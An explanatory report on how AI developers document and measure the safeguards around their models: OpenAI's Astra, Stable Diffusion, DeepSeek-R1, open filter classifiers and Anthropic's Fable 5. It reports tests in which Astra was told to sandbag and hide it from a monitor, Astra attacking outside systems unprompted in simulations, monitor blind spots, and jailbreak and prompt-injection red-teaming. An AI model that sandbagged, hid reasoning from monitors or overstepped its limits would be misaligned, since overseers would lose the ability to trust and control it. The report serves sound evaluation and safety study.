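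### The layers around Astra

The product also screens conversations for misuse. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, decides where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds probes called activation classifiers. When one detects that Astra may be about to produce something harmful, the product stops sending text to the user while another check decides whether to continue.

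These classifiers restrict more than the model has learned to refuse. For example, a biologist may have a legitimate reason to want help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus, but OpenAI lists this kind of troubleshooting among the things its filters restrict. An organisation with a real need can apply to Trusted Access for Biology Research, a programme that loosens some restrictions for applicants OpenAI has vetted.

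A separate monitor checks whether Astra itself is acting against the user's wishes, for example by deleting files without being asked. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. In severe cases, the monitor can pause or end the task. OpenAI admits that the monitor may miss bad behaviour and that, because it runs while the model works, harm can occur before it intervenes.

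The monitor's coverage depends on how a customer reaches Astra. In ChatGPT or Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and let the task continue, but a task stopped in the API can't resume. Some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor in the Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

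A model that can control its chain of thought could also hide incriminating reasoning from the monitor. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

OpenAI tested that possibility by telling Astra to do badly on a coding test and conceal it. The first layer of the production monitor then caught only 2.1% of the cases. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave in both tests, so the results show what the model can hide rather than how often it would try. Still, a developer that reuses a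 monitor with a new model can't assume the monitor will work as well as before.

OpenAI also reviews accounts, as it did for GPT-4. It may ban an account or take a lesser step, such as adding monitoring, applying stricter blocking or withdrawing access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities. Businesses that build on the API can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without blocking the whole app.

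### Results with the safeguards on

The Astra card has figures for several configurations, and OpenAI usually states which one it tested.

| Test | Configuration | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | Model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Harmful biology requests refused | With safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed | With safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |
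| Office tasks with a misaligned outcome | Without confirmation instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office tasks with a misaligned outcome | With confirmation instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The two biology rows come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. They are among the figures in the card that come closest to a rate for a whole product. SecureBio tested a safeguarded configuration and counted both blocks and answers that avoided giving real help. Astra stopped more harmful requests than its predecessor, but it also turned away 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

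Astra scored 82.9% in SecureBio's test of the product with its safeguards, while OpenAI reports 0.998 out of 1 for the model alone on severe biology requests. SecureBio used its own prompts and its own judgement of what a model should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of those requests. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't measure the filters' effect, and the safeguards almost certainly didn't make the product more permissive.

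OpenAI says it trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that they fail on fewer of the same requests. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests, this overlap determined whether five got through or none. To show that the separate training works, OpenAI would need to publish how many of the requests that get past the model also get past the classifiers. SecureBio's combined rate doesn't separate the two layers.

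OpenAI tested the misuse classifiers on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples. In the card, OpenAI reports how the two stages perform together and describes the safety reasoner's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5. Because the company deliberately chose hard cases, the results don't show the error rate on everyday traffic.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of product-level instructions. OpenAI put the models in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management tools, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data. It repeated the test with the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to stop and ask for approval. These instructions more than halved the rate of these outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol but made little difference to Astra, which already did well without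 them. Readers can see that the effect varies by model only because OpenAI published results both with and without the instructions.

OpenAI also attacked the complete system. Its testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. But the testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. These findings apply to the safeguards as a whole, but they don't establish a failure rate, because a determined attacker might find something the testers missed.

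OpenAI's documents differ in how much they tell readers about the product. The seven-point overview covers the misalignment monitor and Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks, but doesn't mention the classifiers that screen for misuse. *Path to Astra* mentions them, and OpenAI warns there that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The system card gives the most detail, although OpenAI describes the card's safeguards chapter as a public summary of an internal report that contains information useful to attackers. Procope and colleagues had suggested a similar division.

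### Different cyber safeguards for different customers

OpenAI also applies different safeguards to the same model for different users. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the first users were a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days. The strongest cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

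| Who uses Astra | What changes |
|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | The model refuses more requests, and the monitoring takes in more context |
| Ordinary customers | Standard refusals apply, and filters also block work such as large-scale searches for software flaws |
| Vetted defenders with Daybreak Blue | OpenAI permits more defensive security work but keeps the monitoring and the blocks on the most dangerous help |
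| A small group of testers | They get the first access to advanced cybersecurity work |

Daybreak Blue is the level of access meant for defenders, such as a company's security team. OpenAI measured its effect on tasks involving proof-of-concept exploits, which help defenders decide what to fix first by showing which flaws an attacker could use. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

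The difference is far larger than the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which completed 90% and 92% of the proof-of-concept tasks with Daybreak Blue. A security team that read only about Astra's capabilities might buy standard access and find that the product refused most of this work. Daybreak Blue still leaves some limits in place. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, many outside the programme's purpose.

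OpenAI therefore has to specify the level of access whenever it reports a cyber result. In *Path to Astra*, it notes beside its exploit results that they reflect Daybreak Blue and "not the default production configuration". Anthropic similarly released one model with two sets of safeguards, but gave each version its own name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI kept one name and one card for Astra, so readers have to check the notes to see which level of access a result reflects.

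### The UK simulations of unauthorised attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran simulations to see whether a pre-release version of Astra would go beyond a difficult cybersecurity exercise and attack outside software that other people rely on. In some runs Astra did so without being asked, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. The institute used other AI models to simulate the results of Astra's actions, so no real system was at risk.

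In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A clear instruction can make a large difference, and an operator can include one in a system prompt.

The 12% figure suggests that Astra's training wasn't enough to keep it within the limits of the exercise, and that OpenAI needs other safeguards for this kind of work. The institute chose a scenario likely to provoke the behaviour, so the figure can't be read as the share of cybersecurity tasks in ChatGPT or Codex that would end in an attack. OpenAI also doesn't specify in its account of the test whether its classifiers and misalignment monitor were active. If they were off, the public product might block or interrupt some of these attacks; otherwise, the attacks happened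 despite them. The institute would have to run the same simulations with and without these safeguards to measure their effect.

There is also some doubt about the result because Astra's chain of thought often included the possibility that the environment was not real, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If the model attacks only when it correctly recognises that the targets are simulated, the result is a much weaker warning about real use. The institute is running further experiments on this. It also notes that in real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so a model's conclusion that its environment is simulated offers little reassurance.

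Astra did better in a test that OpenAI ran itself. The company took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, and planted decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure that a model should leave alone. With the production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

The two tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI tested whether it would attack two planted services, while the institute gave it apparent freedom to reach the wider internet. A good result in one test, even with the safeguards off, therefore isn't enough to predict how the model will behave in another setting. OpenAI likewise writes that observing no attacks in its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

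### A missing card, and cards that keep changing

OpenAI hasn't published a card for every model. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. This reasoning makes sense if a card mainly reports new dangers, but less so if it is also supposed to describe the product. A business that builds on a less capable model still needs to know what the filters block and how often they make mistakes.

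OpenAI now publishes its cards on a deployment safety website, including the gpt-oss model card and the Astra system card. It can cover less capable models there by adding to an existing card. On 22 September 2026, it added an appendix to the Astra card with separate safety results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family. OpenAI warns that Luna may have some good jailbreak scores because it tends to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the two models' safeguards, much as Google refers readers of newer Gemini cards to older ones.

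A week later OpenAI added another appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. Dots are a new product, but they combine an existing model with existing agent capabilities, so under the original idea of a model card OpenAI would have had no reason to document them.

The Astra card also has a dated change log. In the card's first month, OpenAI corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests and removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. Changes to the classifiers or their thresholds will appear in the log only if OpenAI chooses to report them.

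## Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek-R1: filters around downloadable weights

A hospital that runs gpt-oss-120b on its own servers has to supply its own filter. Stability AI included a filter for explicit images when it publicly released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, in August 2022. The filter's code was also public, but the developers didn't document which kinds of image it should block.

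### Stable Diffusion's hidden list

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the filter operated and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter checked each finished image before the user saw it. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture of a horse and the words "a horse" get similar embeddings, so software can compare an image with an idea.

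The filter turned each image into an embedding of 768 numbers and compared it with 17 stored embeddings, each made from a word or short phrase for something unwanted. It measured closeness by cosine similarity,

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|),

where x is the embedding of the image and c is a stored concept. The result is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and if the image exceeded any of them, the filter blacked it out. The filter also held three "special care" concepts. When an image came close to one of these, the filter lowered the other 17 thresholds by 0.01, which made it slightly stricter.

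The developers had stored the concepts only as embeddings, so reading the code didn't reveal the words. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and made close guesses at the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, such as "nude", "porn" and "explicit content", and the special care concepts all described children. No concept covered violence or gore. The filter also didn't block realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited in DALL·E at the time.

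The filter also made some odd mistakes. It blocked 8 of 15 images made from a prompt for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). The test was small, but Mitchell and colleagues had wanted model cards to report this sort of uneven error, and in September 2022 the model behind the filter had no model card.

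These gaps mattered most to people building products. The developer of a picture app for schools might reasonably have assumed that a "safety filter" would catch gore, and so might not have added another. Rando and colleagues asked for three kinds of documentation: an open description of what a safety measure does, a public and regularly updated account of its limits and known weaknesses, and a formal security policy with a contact for people who find new weaknesses. They asked the same of developers of closed models, and noted that OpenAI had described its DALL·E filter without giving the exact concepts it blocked.

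Stable Diffusion's developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the filter's list of words to spare users from explicit content. The researchers considered this a valid reason but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. The developers could have addressed both concerns by publishing the list behind a warning. Publishing it might also have helped people evade the filter, but outsiders recovered the list within weeks of the release, so hiding it mainly kept honest developers who installed the filter from knowing what it blocked.

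The researchers also thought removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent much more misuse than any output filter. This matters most for downloadable weights, since anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can remove the filter.

### How DeepSeek's risk control system works

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and also offers R1 through its own service. Its safety report followed in September, when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The report gives results for the model with and without the filter that DeepSeek uses in its service.

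Some of R1's safety comes from training. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and trained a reward model on them. The reward model judged the whole response, including the chain of thought. DeepSeek used this reward, along with one for helpfulness, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on such rewards risked teaching R1 to exploit flaws in the reward model.

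The hosted service adds what DeepSeek calls a risk control system. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords common in sensitive conversations. It leaves the answer in place if nothing matches. Otherwise, it puts the question and R1's answer into a prompt containing 11 safety standards and sends it to DeepSeek-V3, another DeepSeek model. V3 writes an analysis and lists the numbers of any standards the answer breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. The system uses this result to decide whether to retract the exchange.

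V3 never reviews the answer to a question that contains none of the keywords, so the system misses any harmful answer to such a question. Because the review comes after the answer, a user may also read some of the text before the system retracts it. DeepSeek chose V3 as the reviewer to balance effectiveness and efficiency, and the keyword list avoids sending every exchange to a second large model.

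The standards cover weapons, drugs, hacking and self-harm, but also subjects that other developers might allow. For example, an answer shouldn't predict an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months, or teach people how to get around network restrictions. It must also comply with local policies and laws. DeepSeek prints the whole review prompt in the paper, so other developers can see what it covers and rewrite it. This is close to the openness that Rando and colleagues asked for, although DeepSeek doesn't publish the keyword list.

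### R1 with and without the filter

DeepSeek compared R1 with four rivals of the time on six public safety benchmarks. All scores are percentages, and higher is safer.

| Benchmark | What it covers | R1 in DeepSeek's report | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests | Scams, self-harm, child abuse and similar | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
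| BBQ | Social bias | 96.6 | 92.1 | 97.3 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Attacks written by human testers | 96.2 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| XSTest | Unsafe answers and needless refusals | 95.3 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Requests a model should decline | 94.8 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 95.9 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including copyright | 89.3 with risk control, 35.0 without | 83.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 83.0 |
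| Average | | 95.0 with risk control, 85.9 without | 94.6 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |

R1's average is about the same as its rivals' with risk control, but the lowest in the table without it. Only HarmBench has a separate score for R1 alone, and the lower average combines that score with the same five other scores as the higher one. DeepSeek took the first four sets of results from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, and doesn't say whether HELM tested R1 with risk control active. The lower average, 85.9, could therefore overstate how safe the model is on its own.

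Guo and colleagues attribute R1's poor HarmBench score of 35.0 mainly to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Quoting song lyrics is a copyright problem, which is different from explaining how to make explosives. R1's score without risk control also rose to 58.0 when the test hid the chain of thought, so some of the unsafe material was in the reasoning rather than the final answer. App developers who use R1 can hide that reasoning from users.

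DeepSeek's own tests provide more information about the filter. The company wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection. Safe answers engage with the question and warn about its risks. On a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched human judgements more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks chosen at random from a collection of 2,232. It also translated the original questions into 50 languages and scored the answers.

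| Result (%) | R1 alone | R1 with risk control | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, direct questions | 25.2 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Rejected, direct questions | 5.6 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, with jailbreaks | 85.9 | 4.3 | 26.2 | 12.1 | 30.4 | 29.7 |
| Rejected, with jailbreaks | 1.9 | 87.3 | 21.9 | 79.8 | 57.3 | 25.2 |
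| Safety score, 50 languages | 74.2 | 85.9 | 88.3 | Not reported | 75.2 | Not reported |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of the model's unsafe answers that the filter catches, unlike OpenAI's published results for Astra. With risk control, unsafe answers to direct questions fell from 25.2% to 8.5%, or by about two-thirds. With jailbreaks, they fell from 85.9% to 4.3%, or by about 95%. The estimate assumes that R1 itself answered similarly in both set-ups.

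The filter did better against jailbreaks, possibly because a jailbreak adds text to the question, which gives the keyword list more to match. V3's review prompt also includes an explicit warning about role-playing and other tricks. V3 and R1 were built on the same base model and may share blind spots, but V3 has the easier task of judging a finished answer. When V3 answered the jailbreaks itself without risk control, 36.4% of its answers were unsafe.

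The risk control system mostly turned unsafe answers into rejections, but it also reduced the share of safe answers to direct questions from 69.2% for R1 alone to 64.2%. Both percentages are what remains after subtracting the unsafe and rejected answers. With jailbreaks, the system rejected 87.3% of requests. All the test questions were sensitive, so the results don't measure how often the system interrupts someone who wants a recipe or help with homework.

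The language scores need careful reading because DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. A product that rejected every question would score 80%, higher than GPT-4o or R1 alone. Part of the improvement from 74.2% to 85.9% may come from the generous score for rejections. R1 alone scored at least 60% in all 50 languages, while GPT-4o fell below 60% in two.

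### Which figures apply to a download

The figures for R1 alone apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs them without a filter. The figures for rival models, as Guo and colleagues explain, include the effect of whatever filters the other companies had in place. The comparison therefore can't show whether DeepSeek trained its model less well than OpenAI or Anthropic did. It is still useful to a business choosing between running R1 on its own servers and paying for access to Claude, since it compares what the business would get in each case.

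DeepSeek's summary of the results describes R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions and for the tests in 50 languages, where the two models' scores are close, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 on its own gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and GPT-4o 30.4%.

DeepSeek also writes that R1 performs exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With risk control, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions, its best result in any of the four categories. Without it, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek's claim therefore describes R1 on its website, where risk control is applied, and could falsely reassure a reader who planned to download the model.

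Many people who download "DeepSeek-R1" get one of six smaller models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other companies' open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The smaller models are much easier to run on ordinary hardware. DeepSeek did not put them through reinforcement learning, the stage in which R1 learned from the safety reward, and the safety report has no results for them.

The report shows how R1's standard weights respond to jailbreaks, but not how much harm an attacker could do after retraining them. DeepSeek acknowledges that further fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections. OpenAI tested a deliberately retrained version of gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model.

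DeepSeek advises developers who use open models in their services to add comparable risk controls, and Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) repeats this advice. It is difficult to follow exactly, because a developer can copy the review prompt but has to compile a new keyword list and run V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). DeepSeek's results don't apply to a filter that uses a smaller review model or a different keyword list.

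### Filters released as models

Developers can also download a filter that someone else has trained. Google, Meta and OpenAI publish such filters with open weights and documentation, as Mitchell and colleagues had suggested with their card for the toxicity classifier.

Google's ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025, screens images in roughly the way Stable Diffusion's filter does, but its rules are written in plain language. The developer supplies an image and a written policy, and the classifier estimates the probability that the image breaks the policy by comparing how likely it is to answer "Yes" or "No". The default policies cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* recommends it for screening user inputs, model outputs, or both.

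The accompanying paper, *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, 2025), reports tests of the classifier on about 500 synthetic images for each policy. The classifier caught 90.4% of the violent images, and 80.3% of its flags for violence were correct. In that test, 32% of the images were violent, far more than most services would see. These figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless images. If only one image in 1,000 were violent and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

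The results also depend on which policy defines harm. For sexual content, ShieldGemma 2's F1 score was 88.6% on Google's own images and 64.2% on UnsafeBench, a public set. F1 combines the share of harmful images caught with the share of flags that are correct. Google had relabelled the UnsafeBench images to match its policies, which makes the comparison fairer to a classifier trained on those policies but less useful to a developer with different ones. LlavaGuard, a rival classifier, scored 80.0% for sexual content on Google's images when it used Google's policy and 63.0% when it used its own. Google warns that ShieldGemma 2 is also highly sensitive to how the developer words the policy.

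Llama Guard 4 is Meta's safety classifier for text and images. It labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe and names any content categories violated. Its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists 14 categories, from violent crimes to false information about elections. According to the card's results, which NVIDIA reproduces on its developer site, the classifier caught 69% of unsafe English responses in Meta's in-house test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In the other three settings, which cover other languages and images, it caught between 41% and 61%.

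These numbers are modest, but Meta deserves some credit for publishing them, because developers who read the Llama Guard card will know to expect a lot of mistakes. Google's Gemini model cards have no comparable figures for the filters around its hosted models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss in two sizes, leaves even more to the developer. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer writes a policy and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it, with no fixed list of harms. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a shop could use it to find fake reviews. Developers decide "how, if at all" to act on the results.

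The hardest test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it gets every policy right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the classifier OpenAI uses in its own products. On an older moderation test, all three had F1 scores of about 83%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which may also be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform.

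Only two of the report's ten tables measure how well gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content. The others cover its behaviour as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against but can't prevent once the weights are public. A filter has to process whatever users write, including text meant to mislead it, though OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks less important for these models because users shouldn't interact with them directly. In one chat test, user messages tried to override the system message, and the smaller version resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI doesn't report a similar test with the model working as a filter.

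A hospital cannot predict from these error rates how safe its own product will be. If it ran R1 and screened the answers with Llama Guard 4, it could multiply the share of DeepSeek's direct questions that R1 answered unsafely (25.2%) by the share of unsafe English responses that Llama Guard missed in Meta's test (31%). The result is 7.8%, slightly better than DeepSeek's own service, but it assumes that Llama Guard would miss the same share of R1's unsafe answers as it missed in Meta's test. There is little reason to expect that. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the classifier as designed for the Llama 4 models, and DeepSeek's questions also cover subjects such as marriage and family ethics, which have no category of their own in Llama Guard.

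The filter could also flag good answers to doctors' questions about treatment, because one of Llama Guard's categories is specialised medical, legal or financial advice. The hospital would probably ignore that category, and its product would then differ from the one Meta tested. OpenAI wrote a model card for gpt-oss because of such differences between products. To learn how its own combination of model and filter performs, the hospital would have to test it on the same questions with the filter on and off, as DeepSeek did, and include the ordinary medical questions its doctors ask.

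## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, whereas Astra has the same name at every level of access. The public version is Claude Fable 5, and the version for a small group of vetted partners is Claude Mythos 5. In its launch post, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, "but with the safeguards lifted in some areas".

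Anthropic had released its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to organisations that defend critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Fable 5 was the first such release, with new classifiers around the model. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 as an upgrade.

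The two names don't cover every version. Glasswing partners use the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme to give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. In the launch post, Anthropic calls the biologists' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so a customer can't tell from the name alone which filters apply.

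### What happens when a classifier triggers

Fable 5's new classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which here means training a competing model on Claude's answers. They also cover frontier AI development, where Anthropic at first used a hidden safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the cybersecurity screening. A probe reads the model's internal signals on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

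Suppose a student asks Fable 5 how the outer shell of a virus assembles, and the biology classifier flags the question. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the question to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and tell the student which model answered. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a refusal with a code for the reason. The developer can write software that sends the question to another model, or turn on automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back to Opus, and customers can't change that.

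A developer who overlooks the API setting could therefore build a biology tutor that refuses questions that Anthropic's own chat app, claude.ai, would answer. In the launch post, Anthropic describes the fallback as automatic and "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which fits the apps but not the API's default.

The launch post also says that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The false positive rate can't be worked out from this figure, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the flagged requests were harmless. It acknowledges that it tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model sooner, and that they sometimes catch benign requests. The trigger rate also varies widely between users. Fable 5 falls back to Opus on most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biology student might see Opus in nearly every session,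 while a novelist might almost never see it.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that users should compare Fable 5 with Opus rather than with Mythos 5, which most of them could never have had, because someone who gets Opus 5% of the time and Fable 5 the rest is better off than someone who always gets Opus. He had one false positive himself, when his request to discuss Fable 5's system card went to Opus 4.8. His argument works well for people who use the apps. It is weaker for businesses whose API requests fail, although they can turn on fallback or keep using Opus.

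Anthropic also strengthened its monitoring. It keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, to find attacks spread across many requests and to identify false positives. It promises not to train new models on this data. A hospital with strict rules about patient records might be unable to use Fable 5 because of the 30-day retention, even if the classifiers never blocked its requests.

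Anthropic suspended access to both versions after the launch and later restored it. Users can mistake a stricter filter for a weaker model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) writes that users thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July, but that outside testers found within a day that the weights were the same and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

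### One system card for both versions

In the system card, which is 319 pages long by thezvi's count, Anthropic says that some tests use Mythos 5 without safeguards, to measure the underlying model, and others use Fable 5 with safeguards, to match what the public gets. It chooses between them "depending on context" and says it will label each result.

| Subject | What Anthropic tested | Safeguards | Example of a result |
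|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version; some tests on the final Mythos 5 | Off | 0.56 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221 |
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5 | Off | Working Firefox exploits in 88.4% of attempts |
| Cyber capability | Fable 5 | On | Classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench; no separate capability score |
| Strength of the cyber classifiers | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | On | An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of its tasks |
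| Alignment, main audit | Mythos 5 | Off | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 |
| Alignment, misuse only | Fable 5 | On | Less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic used the helpful-only version for biology tests in which refusals would have hidden what the model could do. It expected this version to be about as capable as the final model but didn't compare them directly. The helpful-only version still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but removing the refusal training therefore doesn't give a perfect measure of capability.

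In the Firefox test, a model has to turn browser crashes into working attacks. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, about a tenth of Mythos 5's rate. Anthropic doesn't report a score for Fable 5, because the model's classifiers trigger so consistently on these tests that Anthropic considers its performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

The ExploitBench result supports this reasoning, but the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag a run. Fable 5 could have done useful work before then, and Opus might continue it. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish scores for runs that Fable 5 begins and Opus finishes. For the launch post, Anthropic tested Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them on, and found that it made no progress on the cyber tasks. This suggests the early turns don't help an attacker much.

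Anthropic tested the classifiers on hacking tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation after a block. It completed 57% of the tasks using Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, and 5% using Fable 5.

Much of the human testing used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards as a substitute for Fable 5. In a public contest, attackers made about 100,000 attempts, over what Anthropic estimates was around 1,000 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. The launch post cites more than 1,000 hours of testing as evidence for Fable 5's classifiers, but the card specifies that the public contest used Opus 4.8. A probe depends on a particular model's internal signals, so Anthropic had to train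 a different one for Opus, and it warns that the two set-ups aren't identical. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's final cyber safeguards and made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it cautions against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreaks took. Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The institute's interim results support this conclusion for long attacks but not for single questions.

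Anthropic tested only Mythos 5 for agentic safety, which covers tasks where the model acts on its own with tools, because Fable 5's classifiers might have blocked or rerouted requests before they reached the model. The results would then have mixed the model's behaviour with the filters'. Google's safety table for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't make clear whether its results reflect the model alone or the model with filters. Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests still included the usual system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of those requests, down from 95.24% for Opus 4.8.

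For prompt injection, Anthropic reports rates with and without a separate set of safeguards. In tests where the model used a web browser, the attacks had these success rates:

| Share of attacks that succeeded | No safeguards | Safeguards in use at the time | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

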